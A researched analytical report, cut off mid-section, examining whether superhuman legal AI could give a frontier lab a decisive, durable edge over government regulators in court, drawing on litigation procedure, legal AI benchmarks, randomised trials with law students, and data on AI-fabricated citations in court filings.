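# Would superhuman legal AI give a decisive edge if governments and courts use AI too?

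## The question and what would count as a decisive edge

Lawyers use large language models to search case law, review documents and draft court papers. If AI becomes better at this work than the best human specialists, the party with the strongest model might win disputes that it would otherwise lose. This matters most for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, because they have each new system before anyone else does and governments want to regulate them. But government lawyers and judges can use AI too, and people disagree about how much of a lab's advantage would remain if they did.

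In a simple invented case, a federal agency orders a lab to withdraw its newest model until government testers have examined it, and the lab goes to court. The lab's lawyers use an internal model, one that the lab uses itself but has not released. The agency's lawyers use a commercial product that is some months behind. The agency's case is slightly stronger on the merits, meaning on the law and the facts, apart from how well either side argues. Labs and the government do meet in court. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic won one ruling against the Trump administration (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*) and lost another (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

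Some rules of judicial review would help the lab in the example. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) explains that a court will usually hear such a challenge only if the order is final and has legal consequences, and the lab can show a concrete injury, which lost sales would supply. The court then decides for itself what the statute behind the order means. Before the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, judges had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. Now the lab only has to show that another reading is better, and a superior researcher and drafter could plausibly help it do so. The agency must also defend its order on the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones afterwards. But judges sometimes defer heavily to an agency's scientific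 and technical predictions, and an order about the dangers of an AI model would probably rest on those.

### How a lawsuit runs

American litigation is adversarial. The two sides find the evidence and make the arguments, and a judge or jury chooses between them. A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the alleged wrong and asks the court for money, a declaration of the parties' rights, or an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. Most defendants in federal court then have 21 days to answer, according to the journalists' guide on the federal judiciary's website. The U.S. government gets 60 or 90 days. Before answering, a defendant can ask the court to dismiss the case, for instance because the court has no power to hear it or because the law offers no remedy for the alleged wrong.

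If the case survives, discovery follows. Each side has to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. Either party can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, because, it argues, no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours it. At trial the plaintiff has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. The overwhelming majority of cases end before trial, by a judge's order or by settlement.

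The loser can usually appeal, and appeals look like the stage best suited to a machine that reads and writes well. Three randomly assigned judges work from the existing record, without new evidence or witnesses, and generally accept findings of fact unless they are clearly erroneous. According to U.S. Courts, judges decide more than 80 percent of federal appeals on the written briefs alone. Their decisions become precedent, which later courts must or usually do follow, and they bind the lower courts in the same circuit, the region the appeals court covers. More than 50,000 cases a year reach the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court hears argument in fewer than 100, so the appeals court's decision is nearly always final. Some statutes also send challenges to agency orders straight to an appeals court, which works from the agency's own record.

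A cost advantage can help a party in settlement without any judge noticing it. *AI and the law* (2024) models settlement between a plaintiff, Quincy, and a defendant, Genevieve. J is the sum the court would award, P is each party's estimate of the chance that Quincy wins, and C is each party's cost of going to trial. Quincy will take no less than P<sub>Q</sub>J − C<sub>Q</sub>, and Genevieve will pay no more than P<sub>G</sub>J + C<sub>G</sub>. They can settle only if Quincy's minimum is no higher than Genevieve's maximum.

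Suppose J is $10 million, Quincy puts Quincy's chance of winning at 60 percent, Genevieve puts it at 50 percent, and a trial would cost each of them $1 million. Both would then prefer any settlement between $5 million and $6 million to a trial. If AI cuts only Genevieve's trial cost, to $250,000, Genevieve's maximum falls to $5.25 million, so the most Quincy can get from a settlement falls by $750,000. If AI cuts both costs to $250,000, Quincy's minimum rises to $5.75 million, above Genevieve's maximum of $5.25 million, and the case goes to trial.

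In a contest over the drafting of rules, a federal agency commonly publishes a draft, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and then issues the final text. There is no judge to persuade at that stage, and the agency controls the wording and the timetable. Once the text is final, a company can look for a loophole, meaning conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The company can start using a loophole without anyone's agreement, and the government has to notice it before it can respond. But the government can then rewrite the rule, which a losing litigant cannot do to a judgment. An agency that changes course has to give a reasoned explanation, but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one.

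The two contests overlapped in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), where the Supreme Court suspended a Clean Air Act rule during litigation because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to respond adequately to one objection raised in comments on the draft. A model that could generate every serious objection to a draft and check which ones the agency had neglected would help a company in both contests, and it would help the agency just as much before it published the rule.

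### Better work, an edge, and a decisive edge

*Preparing for Legal Super Intelligence* (Pereyra, 2025), written for the legal AI vendor Harvey, gives the most explicit definition of superhuman legal AI. It describes an autonomous system that can handle any negotiation, litigation or adjudication, in any practice area, at least as well as the top expert. In litigation, the system would research and draft any motion at the level of a top litigation partner and adjust its strategy to the other side's arguments, without human oversight. Pereyra expects such a system well before general superintelligence, but Harvey has an interest in persuading law firms that it is coming. The definition is still useful, but a system that only equals the top expert is not yet superhuman, so the term here means AI that does legal work, from research to courtroom strategy, better than the best human specialists.

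Pereyra's definition includes adjudication, so a system that meets it could write a judicial opinion as well as a top judge. Courts could therefore use the same capability that helps a litigant. The definition also measures the system against human experts, and outperforming every human lawyer is weak evidence of who would win if the opponent has AI too.

People often conflate three claims about such systems: that AI improves legal work, that it gives one side an edge over the other, and, most ambitiously, that this edge is decisive and durable. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish inputs, outputs and outcomes, which helps to separate these claims. Inputs are what goes into legal work, such as hours and software. Outputs are the briefs and contracts it produces. Outcomes are what clients want, such as a resolved dispute or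 a protected right. A benchmark on which a model drafts excellent motions is evidence about outputs, but it cannot show that the client would have won, because that depends partly on the motion the other side files.

A decisive edge is an advantage large enough to win the legal outcomes that matter most, even on weak merits and against determined opposition. This standard is deliberately demanding. A lab that wins somewhat more of its close cases has an edge, perhaps a valuable one, but rich litigants with good lawyers have plausibly long had the same advantage. A string of wins in cases that competent lawyers thought hopeless would be strong evidence of a decisive edge. A win for the lab in the example above would be weak evidence, because the merits there only slightly favour the agency.

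A durable advantage is a legal gain that lasts after opponents have caught up in AI. An edge can be decisive without being durable. Suppose the lab wins a preliminary injunction, which suspends the agency's order until a hearing or sometimes until after a trial, but later loses the case. If the lab only needed to keep its model on the market for those months, the final judgment comes too late to matter much. A gain can also be durable without being decisive. An appeals court can adopt a narrow reading of a statute in a minor case, and that reading can then help the lab for years.

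The word "decisive" echoes "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2014. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". The paper defines the term more specifically as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents.

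A legal edge is much narrower than either because it works only through institutions that other people run. A judge has to rule, officials have to obey, and the legislature has to leave the statute as it is. An actor with Bostrom's kind of advantage could ignore all of them. A lab that wins every lawsuit still needs the government to respect the rulings, and it has no countermeasure to a new law that is constitutional and clearly drafted.

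### The steps from a better model to a lasting win

For a lead in AI to become a decisive and durable legal advantage, four things have to hold in turn.

The output has to be reliable. A brief that a lawyer must check line by line saves less time than it seems to, and one wrong citation can hurt a case more than a good argument helps it. Models that outsiders can test still have limited reliability on whole assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) cites an October 2026 evaluation by the firm Vals AI using Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. The leading model fully passed only about one-quarter of the tasks. A full pass is a strict measure, and an internal model might do better, but this result is far short of Pereyra's "any litigation".

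A decisive edge requires one side to have better AI than its opponent, counting only the AI that each side can use on the case. If a government can buy a strong model but its lawyers are not allowed to put confidential files into it, the government is as far behind as if the model did not exist. The lead is the number of months by which one party's usable AI is ahead of the other's.

A gap in quality between the two sides' legal work gives an edge only if the decision-maker responds to it. If a judge would have ruled the same way after reading a competent brief, a brilliant one does not change the outcome. A court's own AI would also have its effect here, since a judge with a good research tool may find the answer that the weaker side missed.

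To be decisive, an edge must also produce a lasting result. In the debate about military power, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that if AI improves itself fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt this. Progress may be continuous, with no single step that confers a decisive advantage, and well-resourced rivals may steal the leader's model. Both objections also apply to law, where a short lead would have to produce something that outlasts it, such as a binding precedent.

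The whole claim needs all four steps, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. For illustration, if each step had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole claim would have about a 24 percent chance. A lab that needs only delay doesn't need the last step, so that version of the claim is much easier to satisfy.

### Do the gains cancel?

One school of thought expects legal AI to give little lasting edge once both sides use it. Curl and colleagues argue that legal outcomes often depend on relative rather than absolute quality, so when both parties become more productive, each has to do more and better work to reach the same result. Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, reaches a compatible conclusion, arguing that as technology makes thorough work easier, people come to expect it, and the higher standard absorbs the savings.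 On this view, a superhuman brief would impress a court only until other briefs were as good. The argument is strongest for litigation. Curl and colleagues exempt work such as estate planning, which has no opponent, and regard contract negotiation as less zero-sum than a lawsuit.

The opposing thesis is that the tools do not reach everyone at once. Chang reports that, in the American Bar Association's 2024 survey, AI adoption among American lawyers had risen from 11 to 30 percent in a year, with higher rates at large firms. Those figures are old for this technology and the level has surely changed, but the thesis depends on adoption being uneven. Rules can also keep the gap open. Most states allow only licensed lawyers to apply the law to a person's particular situation, and Curl and colleagues explain that companies may withhold AI legal help from consumers for fear of breaking such rules.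 Curl and colleagues also accept the standard premise of litigation economics that the party with higher costs settles on worse terms, so their own account allows for a one-sided gain.

There is some evidence that access to AI is spreading to people with fewer resources. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* finds that the number of people who represent themselves in federal civil cases has risen sharply since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. If AI is part of the reason, it has reached people who had no lawyer. That would narrow the gap between them and people with lawyers, but it would not change the gap between public and internal models.

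The two theses conflict less than they appear to. The argument that gains cancel applies only when both sides have comparable tools, and a lab with an internal model doesn't meet that condition while its lead lasts. The argument from unequal access establishes a gap but doesn't show whether judges respond to it. Most of the evidence on access also compares the wrong opponents, either large law firms with small ones or companies with consumers. The agency in the example is a government body with its own lawyers, a large budget and the power to demand access to models that nobody else can buy.

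## How well current AI does legal research, drafting and case strategy

The best public models already answer short legal questions better than ordinary practising lawyers. On long assignments, they get most details right but usually miss something. Nobody seems to have measured whether any model can run a whole case better than the best litigators, so the agency in the example couldn't use a test score to judge how strong the lab's internal model is. The evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and randomised trials in which people work with or without AI.

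### Legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* of October 2025 directly compared AI with lawyers on 200 questions about American law, supplied by law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss. Three specialised legal products and ChatGPT answered the questions, as did lawyers from a US firm, who had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy made up 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40 percent and presentation 10 percent. The AI products scored 74 to 78 percent, and the lawyers scored 69 percent.

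The AI products did better than the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points. Where the lawyers did better, their average margin was 9 points. The lawyers led on four of the ten question types, and Vals thinks they did better on questions that needed context or judgement. All participants except ChatGPT did markedly worse when a question involved the law of more than one jurisdiction.

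The result is limited as evidence of exceptional skill because the lawyers represented the average lawyer rather than the top expert, and their shorter answers lost points for leaving out items in the reference answer. Vendors could also withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, so the published scores may overstate the industry's performance. Some participants are also Vals customers. But Vals collected the answers in July 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

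*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with a higher human standard, law professors. Sixteen professors wrote 40 questions that a contract law student might ask, answered them, and then judged nearly 3,000 anonymous pairs of answers. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75 percent of the time, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). They flagged 3.5 percent of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 12 percent of their colleagues' answers. The AI did about as well as the best individual professor, which puts it near the top of the human range for short written explanations. The professors did not test the separate skill of finding the one argument that rescues a weak case.

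### Document review and long assignments

Document review was an early strength. In Vals's first report, from February 2025, a product called Oliver beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. On another task it scored 55.2 percent and the lawyers scored 70.1 percent, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a randomised trial on debt-collection cases that the defendant never answered. Reviewers worked faster and more accurately with an AI assistant that highlighted and cited passages in the file. The design of the tool seems to matter a lot. In an earlier trial by Nielsen and colleagues, highlighting cut the time law students needed by 30 percent, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

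In October, the best model fully passed about a quarter of the tasks in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. Each task is a whole assignment of the kind a partner gives an associate. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes one in which the model receives the files for a fictional $458 million acquisition, with eight important contracts among papers that may not matter. The model has to find the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. An AI grader then checks the memo against 57 criteria that practising lawyers wrote, and the model fails the task if the memo misses any of them. Harvey publishes 1,749 such tasks and keeps another 120 private for testing.

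Harvey's own staff reported the first scores in May 2026 in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026). Two testing firms have since run the private tasks themselves. Artificial Analysis published its results in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) and its successor, *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, and Vals AI published its results in *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026).

| Tester | Date | Leading model | Tasks fully passed | Criteria passed |
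|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | not reported |
| Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI | November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Artificial Analysis | late 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the testers used different software and different AI graders, Harvey corrected some tasks along the way, and the newest Artificial Analysis run gives no credit for work that contains a serious fabrication. Comparisons within one run are more reliable, and they also show fast progress. In Vals's run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, passed 7.1 percent of the tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, passed 16.3 percent.

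The gap between meeting 96 percent of criteria and passing 27 percent of tasks arises largely because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a task has 57 criteria and a model has a 96.3 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it passes only about 12 percent of the time (0.963<sup>57</sup> ≈ 0.12). The actual pass rate is higher, probably because mistakes cluster in certain tasks. Under the same assumptions, a model would have to meet 99.8 percent of the criteria to pass nine tasks in ten. The share of criteria met may matter more to a lab whose lawyers review every draft, but a lab that wants the model to work alone has to consider the share of tasks passed.

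None of these testers reports how a human lawyer would score. A good associate would probably miss some of 57 criteria too, so a pass rate of 27 percent doesn't show that the models are worse than people. Harvey also removed 17 criteria from the private set because no answer could satisfy them. If each had been in a different task, 14 percent of the tasks would have been impossible to pass.

The five leading models in Vals's run are effectively tied, since the standard error near the top is about four points with 120 tasks, and they don't all come from one company. A lab that leads in AI generally may not lead in law. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on a test of open-ended engineering and research problems in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, yet it passed 5 percent of the legal tasks in Vals's run, near the bottom of 44 models. These are public models, though, and a lab's internal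 model could be well ahead of all of them.

More computing effort helps. In the newest Artificial Analysis run, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 8.1 percent of the tasks at medium effort and 15.0 percent at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $2.49 to $6.35. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked and revised a draft had pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, a large difference when the best model passed only 7.1 percent. At these prices, neither a lab nor a federal agency would have to ration its use of a public model in an important case.

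Models score much higher on a second benchmark. *APEX–Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests them on tasks for corporate lawyers, management consultants and investment bankers. GPT-6 Astra succeeds at the first attempt on 73.4 percent of the lawyers' tasks, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, but passed only 7.1 percent of Harvey's tasks in Vals's run. In one APEX task, the model must use three documents to work out two companies' maximum liability for an oil spill. The three grading criteria are each company's figure and the conclusion that the two are equal. Tasks in the current version average about four criteria, according to Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, so a model has far fewer ways to fail than on Harvey's tasks.

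Scores on these tasks have risen steeply. In February 2026 a small model from the company Applied Compute led, after training on almost 2,000 cases supplied by Mercor (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*). The investment researcher Sacra gives its score as 26.6 percent. Mercor revised the benchmark in September, so the two scores may not measure quite the same thing. Training on similar tasks can also raise a benchmark score by more than it raises general legal skill.

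The companies behind these tests have commercial interests. Harvey sells legal AI to law firms. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the contributors to Harvey's benchmark, which ranks their models. Mercor sells expert-written training data, so it benefits when labs see a weakness that more data could fix. Outside testers make biased scores less likely, but they cannot correct a biased choice of tasks.

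### Contracts, briefs and predictions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI funded, is the broadest comparison of finished work. Professionals in 44 occupations turned their own past work into tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human's, without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human in 47.6 percent of comparisons across all occupations. A competitor's model came first in OpenAI's test, which is some reassurance about bias.

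*ORQA* (2026) places lawyers among the occupations where models won at least half of GDPval's comparisons with human professionals. But experts graded only five GDPval tasks per occupation, too few to support strong conclusions about legal drafting. Newer scores are far higher. On Mercor's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88.3 percent on the public tasks across all occupations, and 75.8 percent on an extended version with 132 tasks of Mercor's own. The second score may be lower because the new tasks are harder, or because models have become too well adapted to the public ones.

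The models look weaker at contract negotiation. RedlineBench, whose results are also on Mercor's leaderboard, consists of 140 tasks from three service contract negotiations in which the two sides take four alternating turns marking up the text. It comes closest of all these tests to including an opponent. The highest score is 49.5 percent of the available credit, achieved by Grok 4.7.

There is less evidence on briefs. Harvey's private set has five tasks in each of 24 practice areas, so litigation is a small part of it. In Vals's run, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.2 percent of the litigation criteria, about the same as its average elsewhere. None of these benchmarks has a judge read two opposing briefs and decide which side should win, although that would be the most relevant test for a lab that wants to defeat its regulator.

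None of them tests how well a model predicts court rulings, either. A lab that knew its chance of winning each case could settle the weak ones early and fight the strong ones. Predictions are also useful for testing because they can be checked against the court's eventual ruling. A fair test would need cases that were still undecided when the model's training ended, because the model may remember older results. It would still miss most disputes, because they settle without a ruling.

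The evidence on case strategy is mainly opinion. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence in the United States. The interviewees thought AI was most promising for sifting evidence, such as large volumes of digital records, and least suited to courtroom work and defence strategy. They were judging the tools of 2025, and their opinions are weak evidence of what those tools can do.

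### Trials of people working with AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

Better tools changed that result. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026; first circulated in 2025) gave six assignments to 127 students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned at length before answering, while Vincent AI, a legal product, retrieves sources and then bases its answer on them. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

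o1-preview raised overall quality by about 10 to 28 percent on four of the six tasks, and Vincent AI by 8 to 15 percent, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). On five tasks the students also finished sooner, by 12 to 28 percent with o1-preview and 14 to 37 percent with Vincent AI. The gains in quality were concentrated in litigation work, and neither tool improved a non-disclosure agreement. Much of the improvement was in clarity and organisation. o1-preview deepened the legal analysis in three tasks, but the evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed.

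The published article reports productivity gains of 50 to 130 percent on five of the six tasks. At the top of that range, a person with AI does in an hour what an equally able opponent without it does in about two hours and twenty minutes. Two law firms and the two law schools paid for the trial, and OpenAI and Vincent AI's owner supplied their tools for free.

In an April 2026 follow-up, four Minnesota professors, including Schwarcz, tested about 100 students with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, describes the design. The students had 75 minutes to write a memo on an obscure part of property law from five sources, and only half could use AI. Everyone then wrote a second memo without AI, applying the law to new facts, and had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini.

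Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50 to 70 percent better, and that they still did better on the second memo, when nobody had AI. The final revision helped students with weak drafts, but some strong drafts got worse. Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

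The gain on the first memo is larger than any gain in the earlier trial, but the tasks differ too much to attribute all of the difference to the newer model. If the pattern in the revision task holds for practising lawyers, AI helps the side with weaker lawyers most, which would narrow the gap between a lab's expensive counsel and an overworked agency's. But no experienced litigators used a model from late 2026 in these trials. If a model were better than every lawyer, it might gain little from a lawyer's help, and its quality would then matter far more than the lawyers'.

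### Witnesses, clients and opponents

Nearly all these tests give the model a complete file and a clear instruction. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on conversations between people or on extensive tacit knowledge, and they found that models did worse with less context. In a lawsuit, lawyers often have to get important facts from witnesses who are forgetful or unwilling to help, so they must work out whom to ask and recognize when an answer is incomplete. The client's aims may also be unclear. A lab might prefer a modest settlement to a famous victory that provokes Congress, and a rubric written in advance can't determine which outcome the lab should prefer.

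The example is closer to benchmark conditions than most lawsuits are, because the court would usually work from the agency's record and the lab's aim is fairly simple. But in court an opponent would read the lab's brief and attack its weakest point, which the benchmarks don't test. A memo with one error in 57 items may serve a client well, but opposing counsel will look for that error.

### Why legal quality is hard to score

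Winning its case wouldn't by itself show that the lab's AI was brilliant. Curl and colleagues call legal services credence goods, meaning that buyers find their quality hard to judge even afterwards. A result comes from many small decisions, and a client may have won because of the lawyer or in spite of the lawyer. Even other lawyers find it hard to tell which, so clients rely on proxies such as the prestige of a lawyer's law school. A benchmark score could easily become another proxy.

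Expert grading is a limited test of skill because experts disagree. In GDPval, two human experts agreed on which product was better 71 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. If we assume for simplicity that one product is always truly better and that each expert independently identifies it with the same probability, that probability must be about 82 percent. A model whose work was always slightly better than a human's would then win only about 82 percent of comparisons, though one whose work was obviously better would win more often. But the cases that matter most for a claim of superhuman skill are those where the improvement is too subtle for a human expert to see.

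Open-ended legal answers can be hard for both people and AI to grade reliably. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade such answers, reports that human experts' agreement on a set of Swiss law exams was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a German criminal-law assignment, AI graders without a reference answer showed almost no agreement with human graders. AI graders did much better on a Chinese benchmark with about 12,500 expert-written grading items, where their scores correlated with the experts' at 0.72 to 0.86.

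Detailed criteria therefore make grading more consistent, but they limit what a test can detect. A model that meets all 57 of Harvey's criteria has matched a careful lawyer's checklist, but it scores no higher if it also finds a winning argument that the checklist's author never thought of. Harvey's benchmark can show that a model falls short of expert work, but even a perfect score would not show that it surpasses the best experts.

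Counting wins in court would avoid relying on graders, but detecting a small improvement would take many cases. If better AI raised a party's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, researchers would need roughly 1,600 cases with it and 1,600 without it to detect the difference reliably. No lab has that many lawsuits against its regulators. A decisive edge could be detected with far fewer cases. If competent lawyers gave each of five cases a 10 percent chance and the lab won at least four of them, the chance of that happening by luck would be about one in 2,000. But the lawyers would have to record their estimates before the rulings, because people tend to see a case as more winnable once they know it was won.

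## Fabricated citations and the cost of checking AI's work

A citation to a case that doesn't exist is the easiest error for opposing counsel to find in a brief. Courts hold the lawyer who signed the brief responsible for the error, whichever tool produced it, so a lab can file only as much of its model's work as its lawyers are willing to take responsibility for. How much that limits the lab depends on how often the model fabricates citations and how much it costs to find them.

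### How a false citation reaches a judge

A language model writes by predicting what is likely to come next in a text. American case citations have a rigid format: the parties' names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on many of these can invent a correctly formatted citation without looking anything up, which lawyers and engineers call a hallucination. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes a California court's warning that this is more likely when little or no real authority supports the lawyer's argument. To have a decisive edge, a lab would need to win some cases with weak merits, and those are the cases where it would rely on its model most and where the model is most likely to invent support.

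The *Whiting* briefs contain a good example, although the court never established that AI wrote them. They cited *Jones v. Hamilton County*, supposedly a 2022 decision, for the claim that a certain sanctions statute doesn't apply to people who represent themselves. The cited page belongs to an unfair competition case from a different court. The real *Jones v. Hamilton County* is from 2023, and in it the court upheld sanctions under that statute. A lawyer who vaguely remembered the name could easily have accepted the citation.

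Fabricated citations can reach a court through ordinary lapses in checking. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes a lawyer who drafted a brief with a program called First Drafts and didn't check the cases. A second lawyer discussed the substance of the draft, then signed it without checking the cases either. A local lawyer on the other side had let a colleague add his signature to filings he hadn't read. Some lawyers may not realise they are relying on AI. According to a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026) in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, an English prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court in 2026, apparently from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

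Someone then has to look the case up. In *Whiting*, a footnote in the city's brief made the judges suspicious. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Aldridge v Tussing*, one party pointed out that nobody could find the authorities the other had cited in the Oregon Reports. The other party answered every argument except that one, and the court ordered him to confirm every citation under penalty of perjury. In *Withers*, the court found the false citations itself.

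### Why a legal database helps but doesn't end the problem

Most legal research products use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real documents and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from. The model doesn't have to cite cases from memory, so it invents fewer of them. But the search can miss the right case or return one from the wrong state, the model can misread what it receives, and a later court may have overturned the decision. The database may also have gaps. The city's lead lawyer in *Withers* used research software built for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi.

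The best-known measurement, now mainly of historical interest, comes from a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which found that leading legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports much higher rates for general-purpose models from a 2024 study of questions about federal cases, ranging from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. Charlotin, whose database appears below, has tracked vendors' marketing claims about hallucination, and beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that most vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

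Retrieval still fails in practice. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The Oregon Courts cite a Sixth Circuit case, *United States v. Farris*, in a notice warning lawyers not to trust AI products just because an established company sells them.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) report the newest rates in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT, each the default model for free users at the time, and checked more than 8,000 citations against two databases. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or if its name didn't match its reference. About 25 percent of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57 percent for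 GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates are per citation, so they aren't comparable with the rates per query above. They are also a lower bound, because a real case that doesn't support the lawyer's point counts as correct.

Even a low error rate per citation can leave many briefs with a false citation. If a brief has 20 citations and each has an independent 6.57 percent chance of being false, about 74 percent of briefs will contain at least one false citation. At 1.23 percent, about 22 percent will. To keep false citations out of more than 99 percent of briefs, the model would need an error rate of about one citation in 2,000. Errors probably cluster, so fewer briefs would be affected than this calculation suggests, but each affected brief would contain more false citations.

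GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and a lab would use a far stronger model connected to a good database. There seems to be no comparable figure for late-2026 models. But GPT-5.1's result shows that a newer model isn't automatically better at this, so the lab would have to test its own model.

### What the public count includes

Most estimates of the scale of the problem rely on a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on material that AI made up. Most entries involve fake cases, but false quotations and misdescribed cases also count. An opponent's allegation alone is not enough, although Charlotin does include a few suspected errors in judges' own decisions.

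Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin had counted 712 decisions by December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on November 23, 2026.

The total has more than tripled, but new cases seem to be arriving more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Part of the fall may be because decisions take time to get into the database. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 decisions are from earlier years, but the database held only 712 in December 2025. Charlotin apparently found more than 200 older decisions after that, and will probably find more from recent months.

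People without a lawyer filed most of the false material. Licensed lawyers account for more than 800 cases, over a third of the total, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). The vendor Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 in the database on October 10, or about two-thirds. But Charlotin told Robert that American court records are easier to search, so this share doesn't show that American lawyers are more careless.

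Lawyers for public bodies also submit fabricated citations, as the English prosecutor and the City of Aberdeen's lawyers did. Two examples are too few to tell whether they do so more or less often than private lawyers, but they show that the agency's lawyers in the running example would need the same checks as the lab's.

The database gives no error rate. To calculate one, Charlotin would need to know how many filings lawyers and litigants had prepared with AI, and how many false citations nobody noticed. The count also leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing. Even some public incidents take time to appear. A Stanford CIS analysis of the American lawyers in the database left out one whom judges had questioned about hallucinations at a hearing, because there was no written opinion yet. A fake case is much easier to identify than a subtle misreading, so the database probably understates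 misreadings more. Charlotin thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

### What a false citation costs

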